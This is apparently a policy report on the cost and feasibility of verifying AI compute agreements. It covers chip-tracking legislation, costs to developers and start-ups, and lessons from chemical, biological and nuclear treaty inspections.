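The other objection was that the technology might not work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that Foster had nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not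 respond to requests for comment. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Act, says prototypes already run on H100s. It complains that trade associations want proof at global scale before they allow deployment, when deployment is what would provide that proof.

Nvidia has since moved much closer to the Act's supporters. On November 30 it said that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that can show where each chip is. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that the tool already covers more than 100,000 chips, and Martin (2026) describes it as free in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. This makes it hard to argue that location checks are infeasible or too expensive. It doesn't show that they would stop a determined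 smuggler, and 100,000 chips are a small part of the millions in use.

Supporters have mostly argued from national security. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Act 42 to 0 in March, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. Its chairman, Brian Mast, argued that a country exporting advanced chips needs confidence that they won't reach the Chinese military (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren wants every exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to", according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

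Some people think the Act requires too little. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, points out that the committee's version calls for "periodic" inspections, which a smuggler could prepare for, and that lawmakers had extended the first deadline from 180 days to a year. The department is allowed to keep a register of exported chips, but Rehman would require it to, because the records could help verify a later treaty. Surprise inspections would be harder to cheat, though a company would have to keep staff ready for them all year.

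CBO (2026), the budget office of the US Congress, expected that the information the Act would require from companies without export licences would be readily available, which suggests modest paperwork. But its analysis of mandates on private companies leaves out the security mechanisms, the part of the Act that worries chip makers most. The office did not count these as mandates where they are conditions of an export licence, because exporters have no presumption of getting one.

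Foster wants stricter legislation next year that would require an advanced chip to have a verified licence to operate before it could connect. A chip that can't run without permission is close to what Nvidia objected to in 2025, and is much riskier for its owner than one that only reports its location.

### Could verification pay for itself?

Harack argues that verification could save developers money, partly by replacing other checks. One system might show that a company was following its own standards, national law and an international agreement, so the company wouldn't need a separate system for each. Suppose any one system costs $30 million a year, and adapting a shared system adds $5 million a year for each set of rules. Three separate systems would cost $90 million a year, while one shared system would cost $45 million.

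The company saves money only if it would otherwise need three expensive systems. If national law requires only written reports, the company would save little, and a treaty would add a new $30 million cost. The rules would also have to require similar evidence. A record of which model answered a question is useful to a customer and a treaty inspector, but a regulator can't use it to check whether the company protects whistleblowers. Harack gives no measured savings, so the potential saving is better seen as a reason to design common standards early than as money companies can count on.

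The second possible gain is higher sales. A company could prove to a hospital that it was using the model the hospital had approved, or to a foreign ministry that the service could not keep the ministry's data. Harack expects people, companies and countries to buy more from suppliers they can trust. This is plausible for customers with sensitive data, but no sales figures support it yet. In the illustrative budget, a company earning 50 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales would need $540 million of extra sales a year to cover the full cost, or $140 million if the checks caused no delay.

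A company may not need a treaty to win those customers. A hospital that accepts existing confidential computing has no reason to pay more for a system that could withstand Chinese or American intelligence agencies. An agreement that required inspections of every frontier developer would give none of them an advantage over the others, though all of them might sell more if customers trusted the industry as a whole. Harack adds that a disaster at one company could threaten the others, much as a nuclear accident can threaten the whole nuclear industry. Preventing one might be worth more than any increase in sales, but the benefit wouldn't appear in a company's accounts the following year.

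Market access is a more concrete benefit. Baker and colleagues argue that governments able to check how foreign customers use chips might not need to ban sales to whole countries, and American companies could earn more. The original U.S. Senate bill offered a similar prospect of "streamlined and larger shipments" to more international partners, and Huizenga's version would have the Commerce Department recommend where secured chips might justify looser controls.

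So far Congress has been more willing to add checks than to remove bans. The same defence bill contains the AI Overwatch Act, which is meant to block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line for at least 18 months. Chip makers would not be exempt just because they could prove where their chips were. Verification may still help sales to countries that Washington trusts more than China but suspects of harbouring smugglers.

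Those gains would go first to chip makers and cloud companies, not to AI developers. Cloud companies may already be seeing a similar benefit. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud companies must join Nvidia's monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. Being checked is commercially valuable here only because a dominant supplier requires it, so this is weak evidence that customers would pay more for a verified service.

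### Who could afford it?

Large companies can absorb fixed costs much more easily than small ones, and random sampling adds to their advantage. The number of checks inspectors need hardly depends on how many records a company has, so a start-up would face about as many checks as a large company.

Suppose a start-up has 1,000 chips and a compute bill of $20 million. It loses 2% of its computing, and a month of delay costs it $2 million, both the same share of its compute bill as for the large company. A smaller room and a few staff might bring its fixed costs down to $3 million, but they would still be its biggest item. Checking then costs $5.4 million, or 27% of the compute bill, twice the large company's 13.5%. Without any delay, the start-up's share is almost five times the large company's, at 17% against 3.5%.

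The simplest way to protect small developers is to exempt them. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to work that uses thousands of chips for several months, partly because they worry that unrestrained verification could hinder innovation and concentrate power. This start-up would be exempt unless it grew past the threshold or governments lowered it. Its first year above the threshold would be the hardest because it would have to buy everything it needed for verification at once.

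Renting chips would also reduce the start-up's costs. A cloud company that spread $30 million of fixed costs over 100,000 chips would need to charge $300 a year for each, so the start-up would pay $300,000 instead of $3 million. A manufacturer can also take on some of the cost, as Nvidia does with its free tool, though it may recover the money in the price of its chips.

Some checks would be less risky for developers who publish their models' weights. Because anyone can download the weights, theft by inspectors isn't a concern, and inspectors could recompute a model's answers on their own machines instead of in a guarded room. The training data, the methods and the next model before its release might still be secret.

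These developers would also find it harder to recover the cost of inspection during training. Once the weights are public, any cloud company can run the model and charge customers for a guarantee that it is the original and that the service keeps none of their data.

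## Why did the chemical industry accept inspections when the drug industry resisted them?

No AI company has undergone the kind of inspection that an agreement would require, so estimates of the cost are based on assumptions. The chemical industry has real figures, because international inspectors have visited its plants since 1997 under a treaty that its main American trade association supported. American drug companies opposed a similar system for biology, and the US government rejected it in 2001.

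### How the chemical treaty works

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Satellites can't verify such a ban, because an ordinary chemical plant can make poison gas with widely available equipment. A single step turns thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint pen ink, into mustard gas. The treaty's members therefore set up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, to inspect commercial plants as well as military sites.

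Negotiators sorted chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains weapons and their final ingredients, which have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 contains chemicals that could go into weapons but that industry also makes in modest amounts, and Schedule 3 contains those that industry makes in bulk. The treaty also covers plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals, since some of these plants could switch to making weapons. The ban applies to any toxic chemical without a legitimate purpose, so a new nerve agent is illegal even before anyone lists it.

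The table is based on *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress. The more widely a chemical is used for ordinary purposes, the lighter the rules.

| Chemicals | Yearly amount at which reporting starts | Notice before a routine inspection | Longest routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 100 grams | 24 hours | Agreed for each site |
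| Schedule 2 | 1 kilogram to 1 tonne | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | 30 or 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

Companies report to their own government, which passes the declarations to the OPCW. According to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, figures for the past year are due within 90 days of the year's end, and forecasts for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals are due at least 60 days before the new year begins. The forecast deadline is awkward for a company that makes small batches to order.

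Inspectors then check the declarations against the plant's equipment and records, and may take samples. Managed access lets the plant protect a secret if it can answer the inspectors' question another way. Suppose a company's advantage lies in a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction. The Office of Technology Assessment suggested that the plant could hand over samples of the raw material and the finished product, but not of the mixture in between, which contains the catalyst. Staff can also cover sensitive equipment before the inspectors arrive.

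OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* allows the inspectorate to require only the minimum information it needs and commits inspectors to the least intrusive methods that will do the job. The host may point out equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection. *Article XI Economic and Technological Development* also requires governments to carry out the treaty without hampering members' economic or technological development. Because it does not specify what cost or delay would count as hampering, a company would find the confidentiality rules more useful.

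Any member can also demand a short-notice "challenge" inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council can block it. But no member has ever asked for one, according to OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). The industrial record therefore comes entirely from routine inspections of declared plants.

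### Predicted and measured costs

Some American businesses expected the treaty to hurt them. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* records an April 1997 hearing on the treaty's "destructive effects" on American business, with witnesses from a manufacturing company and a chemical company. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* called the treaty unverifiable and burdensome. The Senate approved the treaty that April by 74 votes to 26, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention*.

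Earlier estimates of the cost of one inspection varied widely. The company that hosted the first American trial inspection, in 1989, put the cost at $10,000 for about 100 hours of work. The Pentagon thought an inspection could cost $200,000 to $500,000 at a large, complex site with secret defence work. The Office of Technology Assessment suspected the Pentagon's range was too high, because some preparation would happen only once and companies would get better at it.

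The measured cost is near the bottom of that range of guesses. US companies must report what each inspection cost them, and *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms*, a 2025 Commerce Department document, gives an average of $11,928, based on 21 inspections that cost $250,488 in total. US prices have more than doubled since 1989, so in real terms an inspection now costs roughly half as much as the first trial. The government spends about twice as much as the company on each visit ($24,731), mostly because it sends staff to host the inspectors.

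The same document also estimates that an inspection takes a company 577 hours, a figure based partly on mock inspections from before the US rules took effect. At the department's hourly rate of $56.52, that time would cost about $32,600, nearly three times what companies reported. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) gives a total burden on industry of 15,815 hours a year, about three quarters of which comes from this doubtful estimate.

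The remaining 3,698 hours are for paperwork, which is less than full-time work for two people across the whole country, although this estimate also comes from an early trial with nine companies. A plant whose activities have not changed can file a one-page form instead of the usual three pages, but this saves only 12 minutes out of more than five hours because staff still have to collect the data. Offering AI start-ups a shorter form might save them similarly little time.

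In *Industry, business support CWC*, the White House also predicted that the treaty would cover fewer than 2,000 American companies, of which about 140 were likely to face routine inspections. Companies and traders now file about 650 declarations, reports and notices a year. Some file several, so the number of companies must be smaller.

Inspections cost the industry as a whole little, partly because there are so few of them. By August 2025 the OPCW had carried out 4,891 inspections at industrial sites in more than 80 countries, an average of about 170 a year. India (2025) complained that inspections had fallen below the pre-pandemic norm of 241 a year. The OPCW then approved 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027 (OPCW 2025). It set aside about €33 million for verification in 2026, less than the $70 million a year in this report's illustrative budget for a single AI company whose work was not delayed.

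These figures leave out the theft of trade secrets, the loss that worried companies most. The Commerce Department acknowledges that companies, particularly small ones, may also lose profitable working time, which nobody has measured. The Bureau of Industry and Security asks for evidence of commercial harm every year because the Senate required an annual certification on this. When the department invited comments on the reporting burden in 2025, it received none. The lack of comments is weak evidence, but an industry suffering serious harm would probably have complained.

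Low cost is also a poor measure of success, because light inspections of honest companies did nothing about governments that might hide or use chemical weapons. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, and the OPCW verified the destruction of more than 1,300 tons of declared chemicals. But it could never confirm that Syria had declared everything, and it later identified the Syrian armed forces as responsible for some chemical attacks.

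An AI agreement could have costs like these only if its inspections were similar. Chemical inspections typically last a few days, whereas the network taps and power meters that researchers propose for data centres would run continuously. The chemical treaty allows continuous monitoring with instruments at Schedule 1 plants, but the OPCW has never used it at a commercial plant in the United States. The measured record is therefore a good guide to the cost of declarations and short visits, but it provides almost no evidence about the cost of permanent monitoring.

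### The failed biological protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. In 1995 its members began negotiating an additional agreement, called a protocol, that would have created an inspection system. By the spring of 2001 Tibor Tóth, the Hungarian diplomat who chaired the talks, had drafted a compromise. Governments would declare biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories and certain production plants. Inspectors would visit some declared sites at random and could investigate suspected violations. Like the chemical treaty, the draft had rules to protect confidential information.

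PhRMA, the American drug companies' trade association, opposed the routine visits. It could accept an investigation when there was good evidence of a violation, but argued that visits to plants under no suspicion would put confidential business information at risk. A drug company might also suffer if customers heard that weapons inspectors had visited its factory, even if the inspectors found nothing.

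Several governments tested these fears in the 1990s with practice visits to vaccine and drug plants. British officials, among others, reported that managed access could protect commercial secrets. The visits made the fears look less serious but couldn't settle the question, because the visitors generally had no reason to steal anything. Chemical companies had raised a similar objection to their own trial inspection, which cost $10,000, warning that real inspections involving foreigners might cost more.

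In July 2001 the US negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not support the draft, even with changes. He argued that it would do little to expose cheating but would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The talks ended without an agreement, and in December the United States tried to end the negotiating group's mandate.

Daley attributes the failure partly to disputes over commercial confidentiality and partly to disputes over biodefence and export controls, so the drug companies were not solely to blame. Their objection gave the US government one of its reasons for refusing, but the government had other complaints and would probably have refused anyway.

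Governments are still pursuing verification. In December 2022 the convention's members set up a working group on strengthening it, including through compliance and verification measures. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. As of August 2026 the convention still had no standing international verification system, as Daley noted.

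### Industry's part in drafting

Chemical companies joined the negotiations early. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned more than 90% of American production capacity, began supporting a ban in 1978. In 1989, about 400 delegates from more than 60 countries met in Canberra, where companies representing about 95% of the world's chemical production capacity talked with the diplomats. An industry group then met regularly with the negotiators in Geneva and helped write the procedures for inspecting commercial plants. The Los Angeles Times' *Ratify the Chemical Weapons Treaty as a Force Against Terrorism* attributed the association's unconditional support to this close involvement.

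In June 1991 the association and its foreign counterparts even asked for more inspections. The draft treaty concentrated on plants that made dual-use chemicals, and most of those plants were in Western countries. The industry proposed random inspections of every plant in the world that could make chemical weapons or their ingredients. Any one plant would probably not be visited, and the burden would be spread more evenly between countries. In return, the companies wanted procedures that protected their business interests. Negotiators accepted part of the proposal. The industry's request is good evidence that an industry can prefer a wider inspection system if it also covers foreign competitors.

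The chemical companies had decided to support a ban before they helped draft it, so taking part in the drafting does not fully explain their support. By 1978 they no longer made chemical weapons, so a ban would cost them no sales. Public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange during the Vietnam War had also taught them that military work could ruin their reputation. By contrast, after the First World War, when some companies were heavily involved in making chemical weapons, the industry successfully lobbied the Senate against ratifying the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of these weapons.

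Drug companies in the 1990s did not sell biological weapons either, so lost sales can't explain why they resisted inspection. But lost sales matter a great deal for AI agreements. A notice rule would not affect AI companies' sales, while a training cap or a research ban would put them closer to the position of the chemical companies in 1925.

Shih and colleagues argue that working out how to verify AI agreements in practice will require engaging with people in the industry. The chemical case supports this for the design of inspections. Engineers who run data centres know which records already exist and which inspection equipment would interrupt their work. The chemical case gives much less reason to expect that consultation would persuade a company to accept a rule against its most profitable product.

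### Trade penalties for countries that stay out

The chemical treaty also made staying out expensive. Members may not trade Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals with countries that have not joined. The Chemical Manufacturers Association estimated that American companies would put $500 million to $600 million a year of two-way trade at risk if the United States failed to ratify. The White House's *Industry strongly supports CWC* described the same estimate as $600 million a year in sales, although two-way trade also includes imports. The association's president, in a letter quoted in *Business backs the CWC*, warned of losing hundreds of millions of dollars in overseas sales, in an industry with $60 billion of exports.

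This prediction came from a group campaigning for ratification, and it was never tested because the United States ratified four days before the treaty took effect. But even if the estimate was far too high, the penalty would outweigh the burden of inspection. Companies earning a profit of only 1% on $500 million of trade would lose $5 million a year if the United States stayed out. The reported cost of inspections, plus paperwork valued at the Commerce Department's hourly rate, comes to less than $500,000 a year.

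The threat of lost sales probably made chemical companies lobby harder when ratification was in doubt, but it can't have created their support, which began almost twenty years before the threat arose. American drug companies had no comparable sales at stake when their government rejected the biological protocol in 2001.

Some drug companies had already accepted foreign inspectors. The Office of Technology Assessment found that a few American makers of sterile injections and eye medicines let the British Medicines Control Agency into their plants because they wanted to sell in Britain. The companies received one or two months' notice and paid for the inspections, and the agency needed their permission to release any information. British safety regulators were less threatening than weapons inspectors from rival countries. But these companies evidently did not object to inspectors simply for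 being foreign, and access to a valuable market was enough to overcome whatever objections they had.

An AI agreement could carry an even stronger penalty, since few companies make advanced chips and the machines that produce them. A small country that wanted those chips would have good reason to join if all the suppliers belonged. The penalty would work less well against the United States or China, because each is large enough that cutting off trade would also hurt the members, and each is trying to depend less on the other. Even in chemistry, penalties have not brought in every country. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan were still outside the treaty in 2025.

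### Is the forbidden activity easy to recognise?

A chemical inspector can often tell from a sample whether a plant has made a weapon. Sensitive instruments detect traces of the weapon or its breakdown products in the production line, the waste or even the walls and floor. But a cheater might obscure the evidence by scrubbing the equipment or using it afterwards to make a closely related product. Making the pesticide methyl-parathion, for example, could mask earlier production of the nerve agent sarin. Inspectors may then need to send a sample to an outside laboratory.

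Inspectors can learn less from a biological site than from a chemical one. The same fermenter, and sometimes the same organism, can be used to make either a vaccine or a weapon. Quantities are also less informative, because organisms multiply. A single bacterium that divides every half hour has about a million descendants after ten hours. A government could therefore destroy its stock before a visit and grow more from a tiny sample afterwards. A chemical weapons programme needs tonnes of ingredients, which should appear in someone's accounts.

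This difference also helps explain the industries' reactions. An inspector who can settle the question with a sample has less reason to ask about anything else. Otherwise, the inspector will want to know what the plant is for, who works there and how the process runs, which are the things a company most wants to keep private.

AI has features of both. Chips are easier to count than bacteria, so a compute threshold resembles a limit on tonnes of chemicals. But a finished model is more like an organism, because anyone with one copy can make another. Computing also leaves no physical residue, and a data centre can erase its memory much faster than a plant can scrub its pipes, so proposals for AI depend on records that inspectors receive as the work happens. Restrictions on research would be even harder to check, and the failed biological talks are probably the better comparison for them.

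### What could a visitor steal?

Drug companies had more to lose from a leak than many chemical companies did. The standard ways of making most bulk chemicals were already public, and a producer's advantage often came from small improvements in cost or purity. New drugs that reached the market in the 1980s took an average of 12 years and about $194 million (in 1990 dollars) to develop. In biotechnology, the organism itself may be the secret, so anyone who left the factory with a sample could have the whole invention.

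Chemical companies had valuable secrets too. Rohm and Haas spent more than five years investigating the theft of a latex paint formula and traced it to an Australian competitor that was copying the product "molecule for molecule". In a 1992 survey, eight of the 11 chemical companies that replied reported attempts to steal business information, though companies that had suffered thefts may have been more likely to reply. The companies estimated that six of the thefts cost them $86 million in total.

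The chemical industry accepted inspection despite all this, so having valuable secrets does not rule it out. Acceptance seems to depend more on whether inspectors need to see those secrets to do their job. They can check a chemical plant without learning the recipe for its catalyst. The Office of Technology Assessment also noted that spies had many other ways to get such information, so inspections might add only slightly to the risk.

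AI developers are in a position closer to that of the drug companies. The inspections that Wasil and colleagues describe for AI developers could include interviews, audits of documents and training records, and perhaps code reviews. All of these would expose the methods that make one company's model better than another's. Inspecting models in a guarded room that released only a pass or fail result would bring AI closer to the chemical industry's position, but only once engineers have shown that such a room works against a hostile state.

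### Governments have secrets too

Some of the resistance to inspections came from the US government. It at first favoured the chemical industry's 1991 proposal for wider inspections, then helped to narrow it because some highly sensitive military sites produced or stored chemicals that the treaty covered. American negotiators often spoke publicly about protecting trade secrets, but the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that protecting national security information from foreign inspectors had been a much greater problem in the talks.

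The dispute over biodefence in the biological talks followed the same pattern. A laboratory that develops defences against anthrax may have to study how someone would use it as a weapon, and a government may not want a rival to see the results. When such a government objects to inspections on behalf of its companies, it can also be protecting its own laboratories. A government's statements about business confidentiality are therefore unreliable evidence of what companies would accept.

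Frontier AI combines commercial and military interests more closely than most chemical plants do, because both kinds of work may share a data centre. Negotiators could agree to keep military computing in separate buildings under different rules, which would make commercial inspections easier to accept. But a rival would then worry about what was happening in the buildings its inspectors couldn't enter.

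## Did nuclear inspections put inspected industries at a disadvantage?

Governments have argued before about inspections that cover some countries' industries but not others'. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and forbids its other members to make nuclear weapons. It also requires those other members, but not the five, to open all their peaceful nuclear work to inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). During the negotiations, West Germany, Japan and others feared that inspectors would burden their nuclear companies and learn the companies' secrets while American and British competitors went uninspected.

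### What the inspected countries feared

West Germany was the most vocal critic. *Reasons for West German Opposition to the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Hughes, 1967), a secret US State Department memo, lists its objections. West Germany feared that inspectors from communist countries might spy on German companies, and that the Soviet Union might cripple a civilian project by alleging that it was secretly meant for weapons. It also objected that countries with weapons programmes would get useful civilian technology as a by-product. German experts disagreed about this last point. A reactor specialist told ministers that missing the by-products would do no damage, while the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker warned that the treaty would harm industry and research.

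British diplomats heard similar worries in Brussels, Rome and other European capitals, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive. Japan asked for an international inspection system, according to the Wilson Center. But its foreign minister told an American envoy that countries with and without nuclear weapons should face the same procedures, according to a record at the National Security Archive.

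Hughes did not think industrial fears were the main reason for German opposition. Many West Germans resented a treaty that would leave their country permanently below Britain and France, and some wanted to keep open the possibility of a European nuclear force, but these objections were harder to raise in public than a complaint about trade secrets.

Some of the commercial worry was real, though. In May 1968, a West German ambassador said that industrial espionage was a dead issue, but his colleague Rolf Ramisch contradicted him, according to a cable from Australia's mission to the United Nations to its Department of External Affairs (1968). Ramisch said that German companies and some American fuel companies still worried about the plants that made and processed reactor fuel, where a small adjustment could be worth a lot of money over many years. This complaint was narrower and more convincing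 than the one politicians were making.

### The American and British offers

On December 2, 1967, President Lyndon Johnson offered to let the IAEA inspect all American nuclear activities except those with direct national security significance. The Press' *Nuclear Treaty Appeals* (1967) reported that the offer covered more than 80 reactors and left out only six, all at military sites. Britain made a similar offer two days later. According to Hansard (1967), the minister who announced it thought France was unlikely to follow and could give no assurance about the Soviet Union or China.

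Britain offered to accept IAEA inspections to show other countries that inspection would not put them at a "commercial disadvantage", according to the preamble to a later version of the arrangement, the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2018). But for national security reasons Britain can remove a plant from the list of those open to inspection, and the IAEA routinely inspects only the listed plants that it selects. The original offer took legal effect on August 14, 1978, according to the European Commission's *Draft Council Decision approving the "Subsidiary Arrangements" supplementing the Agreement* (1979), almost eleven years after Britain announced it.

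Inspections in the weapon states have been extremely limited ever since. *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy* (Hibbs, 2013) attributes this mainly to cost. A country that already has nuclear weapons has little need to steal material from its own power stations, so inspecting them adds almost nothing to security. In 1996 an American laboratory estimated that covering all the nuclear material in the five weapon states, India, Pakistan and Israel would take 35,000 inspector-days a year, compared with the 8,200 the IAEA was then using for all its existing work.

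That reasoning is sound for preventing the spread of weapons, but it does not address the complaint about competition. A German fuel company cared whether its American rival also had inspectors in its factory, and the rival usually did not. The burden was unequal, as West Germany and Japan had feared, and Hibbs found that some governments were still pressing for more inspections in the weapon states in 2013. Whether the inequality mattered commercially depends on how heavy the burden was.

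### How the standard agreement limited the burden

In April 1970 the IAEA's board set up a committee to write a model agreement for the inspected countries. West Germany and other states with large nuclear industries had signed the treaty but would not ratify it until they were satisfied with the inspections, which gave them a strong bargaining position. After 82 sessions the committee produced INFCIRC/153, as the text is known from its document number, published by the IAEA as *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972).

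Under this text, each country keeps accounts of its own nuclear material, and the IAEA verifies them with its own measurements. Once a country and the IAEA have agreed on a plant's "strategic points", routine inspectors may go only to those points and to the records. They may not operate equipment or give orders to staff. The country can refuse a particular inspector, which was one answer to the fear of Soviet spies. It can also show sensitive design documents on its own premises instead of sending them to Vienna.

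The country can also ask for a boundary around a process step that involves a company's commercial secrets. Inspectors then measure what enters and leaves the area without studying the step itself. This would have suited the fuel makers Ramisch described, because inspectors who know how much uranium goes into a machine learn little about the adjustments that improve the fuel.

The duty not to hamper a country's economic and technological development is vague, like the similar duty in the chemical treaty. But the nuclear text also sets numerical limits on routine inspection. An inspector-day is one inspector at a plant for up to eight hours. Each reactor adds at most 50 inspector-days a year to a country's total. For plants handling plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, the allowance is

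inspector-days per year = 30 × √*E*, or 450 if that is higher

where *E* is the larger of the plant's stock and its yearly output, in kilograms of plutonium or an equivalent measure for uranium. A plant that ships 1,000 kilograms of plutonium a year could therefore receive up to about 950 inspector-days, the equivalent of between two and three inspectors every day. The square root favours large plants: one with four times the output has only twice the allowance. The heaviest inspection falls on the few plants whose material could go into a bomb most easily.

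Ungerer (1971), West Germany's representative in Vienna, wrote in *Safeguards* that these provisions had largely dispelled the industrial states' fears. He thought the remaining fears could disappear once the weapon states' civilian plants were also under inspection and everyone had some practical experience. Ryukichi Imai of the Japan Atomic Power Company was more guarded in an article published alongside Ungerer's. He regretted that the committee had lacked time to discuss the frequency of inspections more thoroughly, and warned that much would depend on the detailed arrangements for each country.

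A better text was not enough to bring every country into the treaty. West Germany waited for a further agreement between the IAEA and Euratom, the European Community's nuclear inspectorate. Tsuzaki (2014), in *West Germany's Diplomatic Actions to Bring forward the Conclusion of the IAEA-EURATOM agreement*, calls this an essential precondition for German ratification. Japan, Italy and South Korea ratified only after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and *The Smiling Buddha effect* attributes this partly to American and Canadian threats. Their ratification is therefore weak evidence that their companies had stopped worrying.

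### One material balance

Nuclear accounting resembles the stocktaking that a shop does. The plant measures its stock, records everything that arrives and leaves, and measures the stock again. Suppose a plant that separates plutonium from used reactor fuel has these figures for one year:

| Entry | Kilograms of plutonium |
|---|---|
| Measured stock at the start | 100 |
| Plutonium received in used fuel | +1,000 |
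| Plutonium shipped to customers | −1,000 |
| Plutonium in measured waste | −5 |
| Stock that should remain, according to the books | 95 |
| Measured stock at the end | 92 |
| Material unaccounted for | 3 |

The missing three kilograms may be stuck in the pipes, or may never have existed, because every measurement has some error. If the plant can measure the year's flow only to within 1%, the error is about 10 kilograms. That is more than the 8 kilograms of plutonium that the IAEA uses as the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, so measurement error could hide a theft of that size.

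Ramisch raised this problem in 1968. He put the uncertainty of inspections at 1% to 2% and calculated that this share of the world's expected 1980 plutonium production would be enough for several hundred weapons. The Australian who reported the conversation objected that most of this plutonium would be unsuitable for weapons. But the limit Ramisch identified is real, and it gets worse as plants grow, because a 1% error means more plutonium in a larger plant.

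The IAEA therefore supplements the accounts with seals and cameras, which show whether anyone has opened a container or moved material by an unexpected route. In 2025 it maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). A camera recording a storage pond all year reveals much less about a company's methods than an engineer walking through the production line would.

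### What happened to the inspected industries

The inspected industries grew quickly. By the late 1980s nuclear power supplied about a third of West Germany's electricity, and Japan had 54 reactors by early 2011. In 1975 West Germany also agreed to sell Brazil a complete set of nuclear technology, over strong American objections. West German industry would probably not have been competing for such a contract if inspections had badly weakened it.

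Enrichment, the process that turns natural uranium into reactor fuel or bomb material, is a harder test because the technology is so sensitive. In 1968 West Germany, Japan and Italy told Washington that the treaty must not inhibit enrichment. West Germany and the Netherlands, which were developing centrifuges together, then joined Britain to create Urenco. Its German and Dutch plants have operated under IAEA inspection, and the company became one of the world's largest enrichers. After the last old American enrichment plant closed in 2013, Urenco's plant in New Mexico was the only commercial enrichment plant left in the United States.

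Urenco won mainly because centrifuges use a small fraction of the electricity that the old American process needed, and inspection did not cancel out that advantage. In the early 1980s, the centrifuge countries and the inspectorates agreed on a way to protect the machines' design during inspections. Inspectors do most of their work outside the centrifuge halls and make a limited number of unannounced visits inside to check that nobody has rearranged the pipes to make bomb material.

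The best-known leak of centrifuge secrets came from an employee rather than an inspector. Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer at a Dutch firm that worked on the centrifuges, took designs to Pakistan in the 1970s. Inspectors may also have leaked secrets without the public learning of it. A company that had copied a competitor's fuel from an inspector's notes would have good reason to hide it, so even a lack of publicly known leaks would be weak evidence that inspectors kept secrets safe.

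Inspectors spend little time at an average nuclear site. They spent more than 14,000 days at sites in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and in 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verifications at over 1,300 sites. Dividing the 2023 days by the 2024 number of sites gives roughly 11 days per site per year, although a plutonium plant gets far more and many small sites get far less.

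The inspectorate is also fairly cheap. A figure Hibbs quotes implies its inspection budget was somewhat over $100 million in 2013. This excludes what plants spend on measurements, records, escorts and interrupted work. Under the standard agreement, each side pays its own expenses, except that the IAEA also pays for extra measurements its inspectors request and for extraordinary costs it has agreed to in advance. A plant would have to keep some of these records anyway, since its material is valuable and dangerous. The remaining costs could be noticeable for a company even if its industry was growing.

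Companies can reduce that expense by planning for inspectors before they build. Xinhua reported that the IAEA counts closer work with industry on such designs among its main advances since 2022. Madden (2026), an IAEA evaluator, described in *Viewpoint* plans for a training day on inspecting new kinds of reactor. AI companies could also save money by leaving room for network taps in new data centres, instead of shutting down finished ones to install them.

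### Accidents, prices and public opposition

Germany and Japan later lost much of their nuclear industry. Japan shut down its reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and has restarted only some of them. Germany, where public opposition had been strong since the 1970s, closed its last reactors in 2023. Inspections are a poor explanation for either decline, because they had been in place for decades by then and had not suddenly become more burdensome.

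The United States provides a rough comparison, since its plants were mostly free of international inspection. If inspections had been a major handicap, American companies should have pulled ahead. Instead, American utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, while Japan, whose plants were inspected, kept building. The American cancellations came as demand for electricity slowed and construction costs and interest rates rose. New orders had stopped even before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

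France, a weapon state, expanded even faster than Japan. Its speed more likely came from a national utility with steady government support and a standard reactor design than from freedom from inspection, because Euratom inspected civilian nuclear material in France too. These countries differed in so many ways that comparing them can rule out a large effect of inspection, but not a small one, such as 1% or 2% on costs.

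### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

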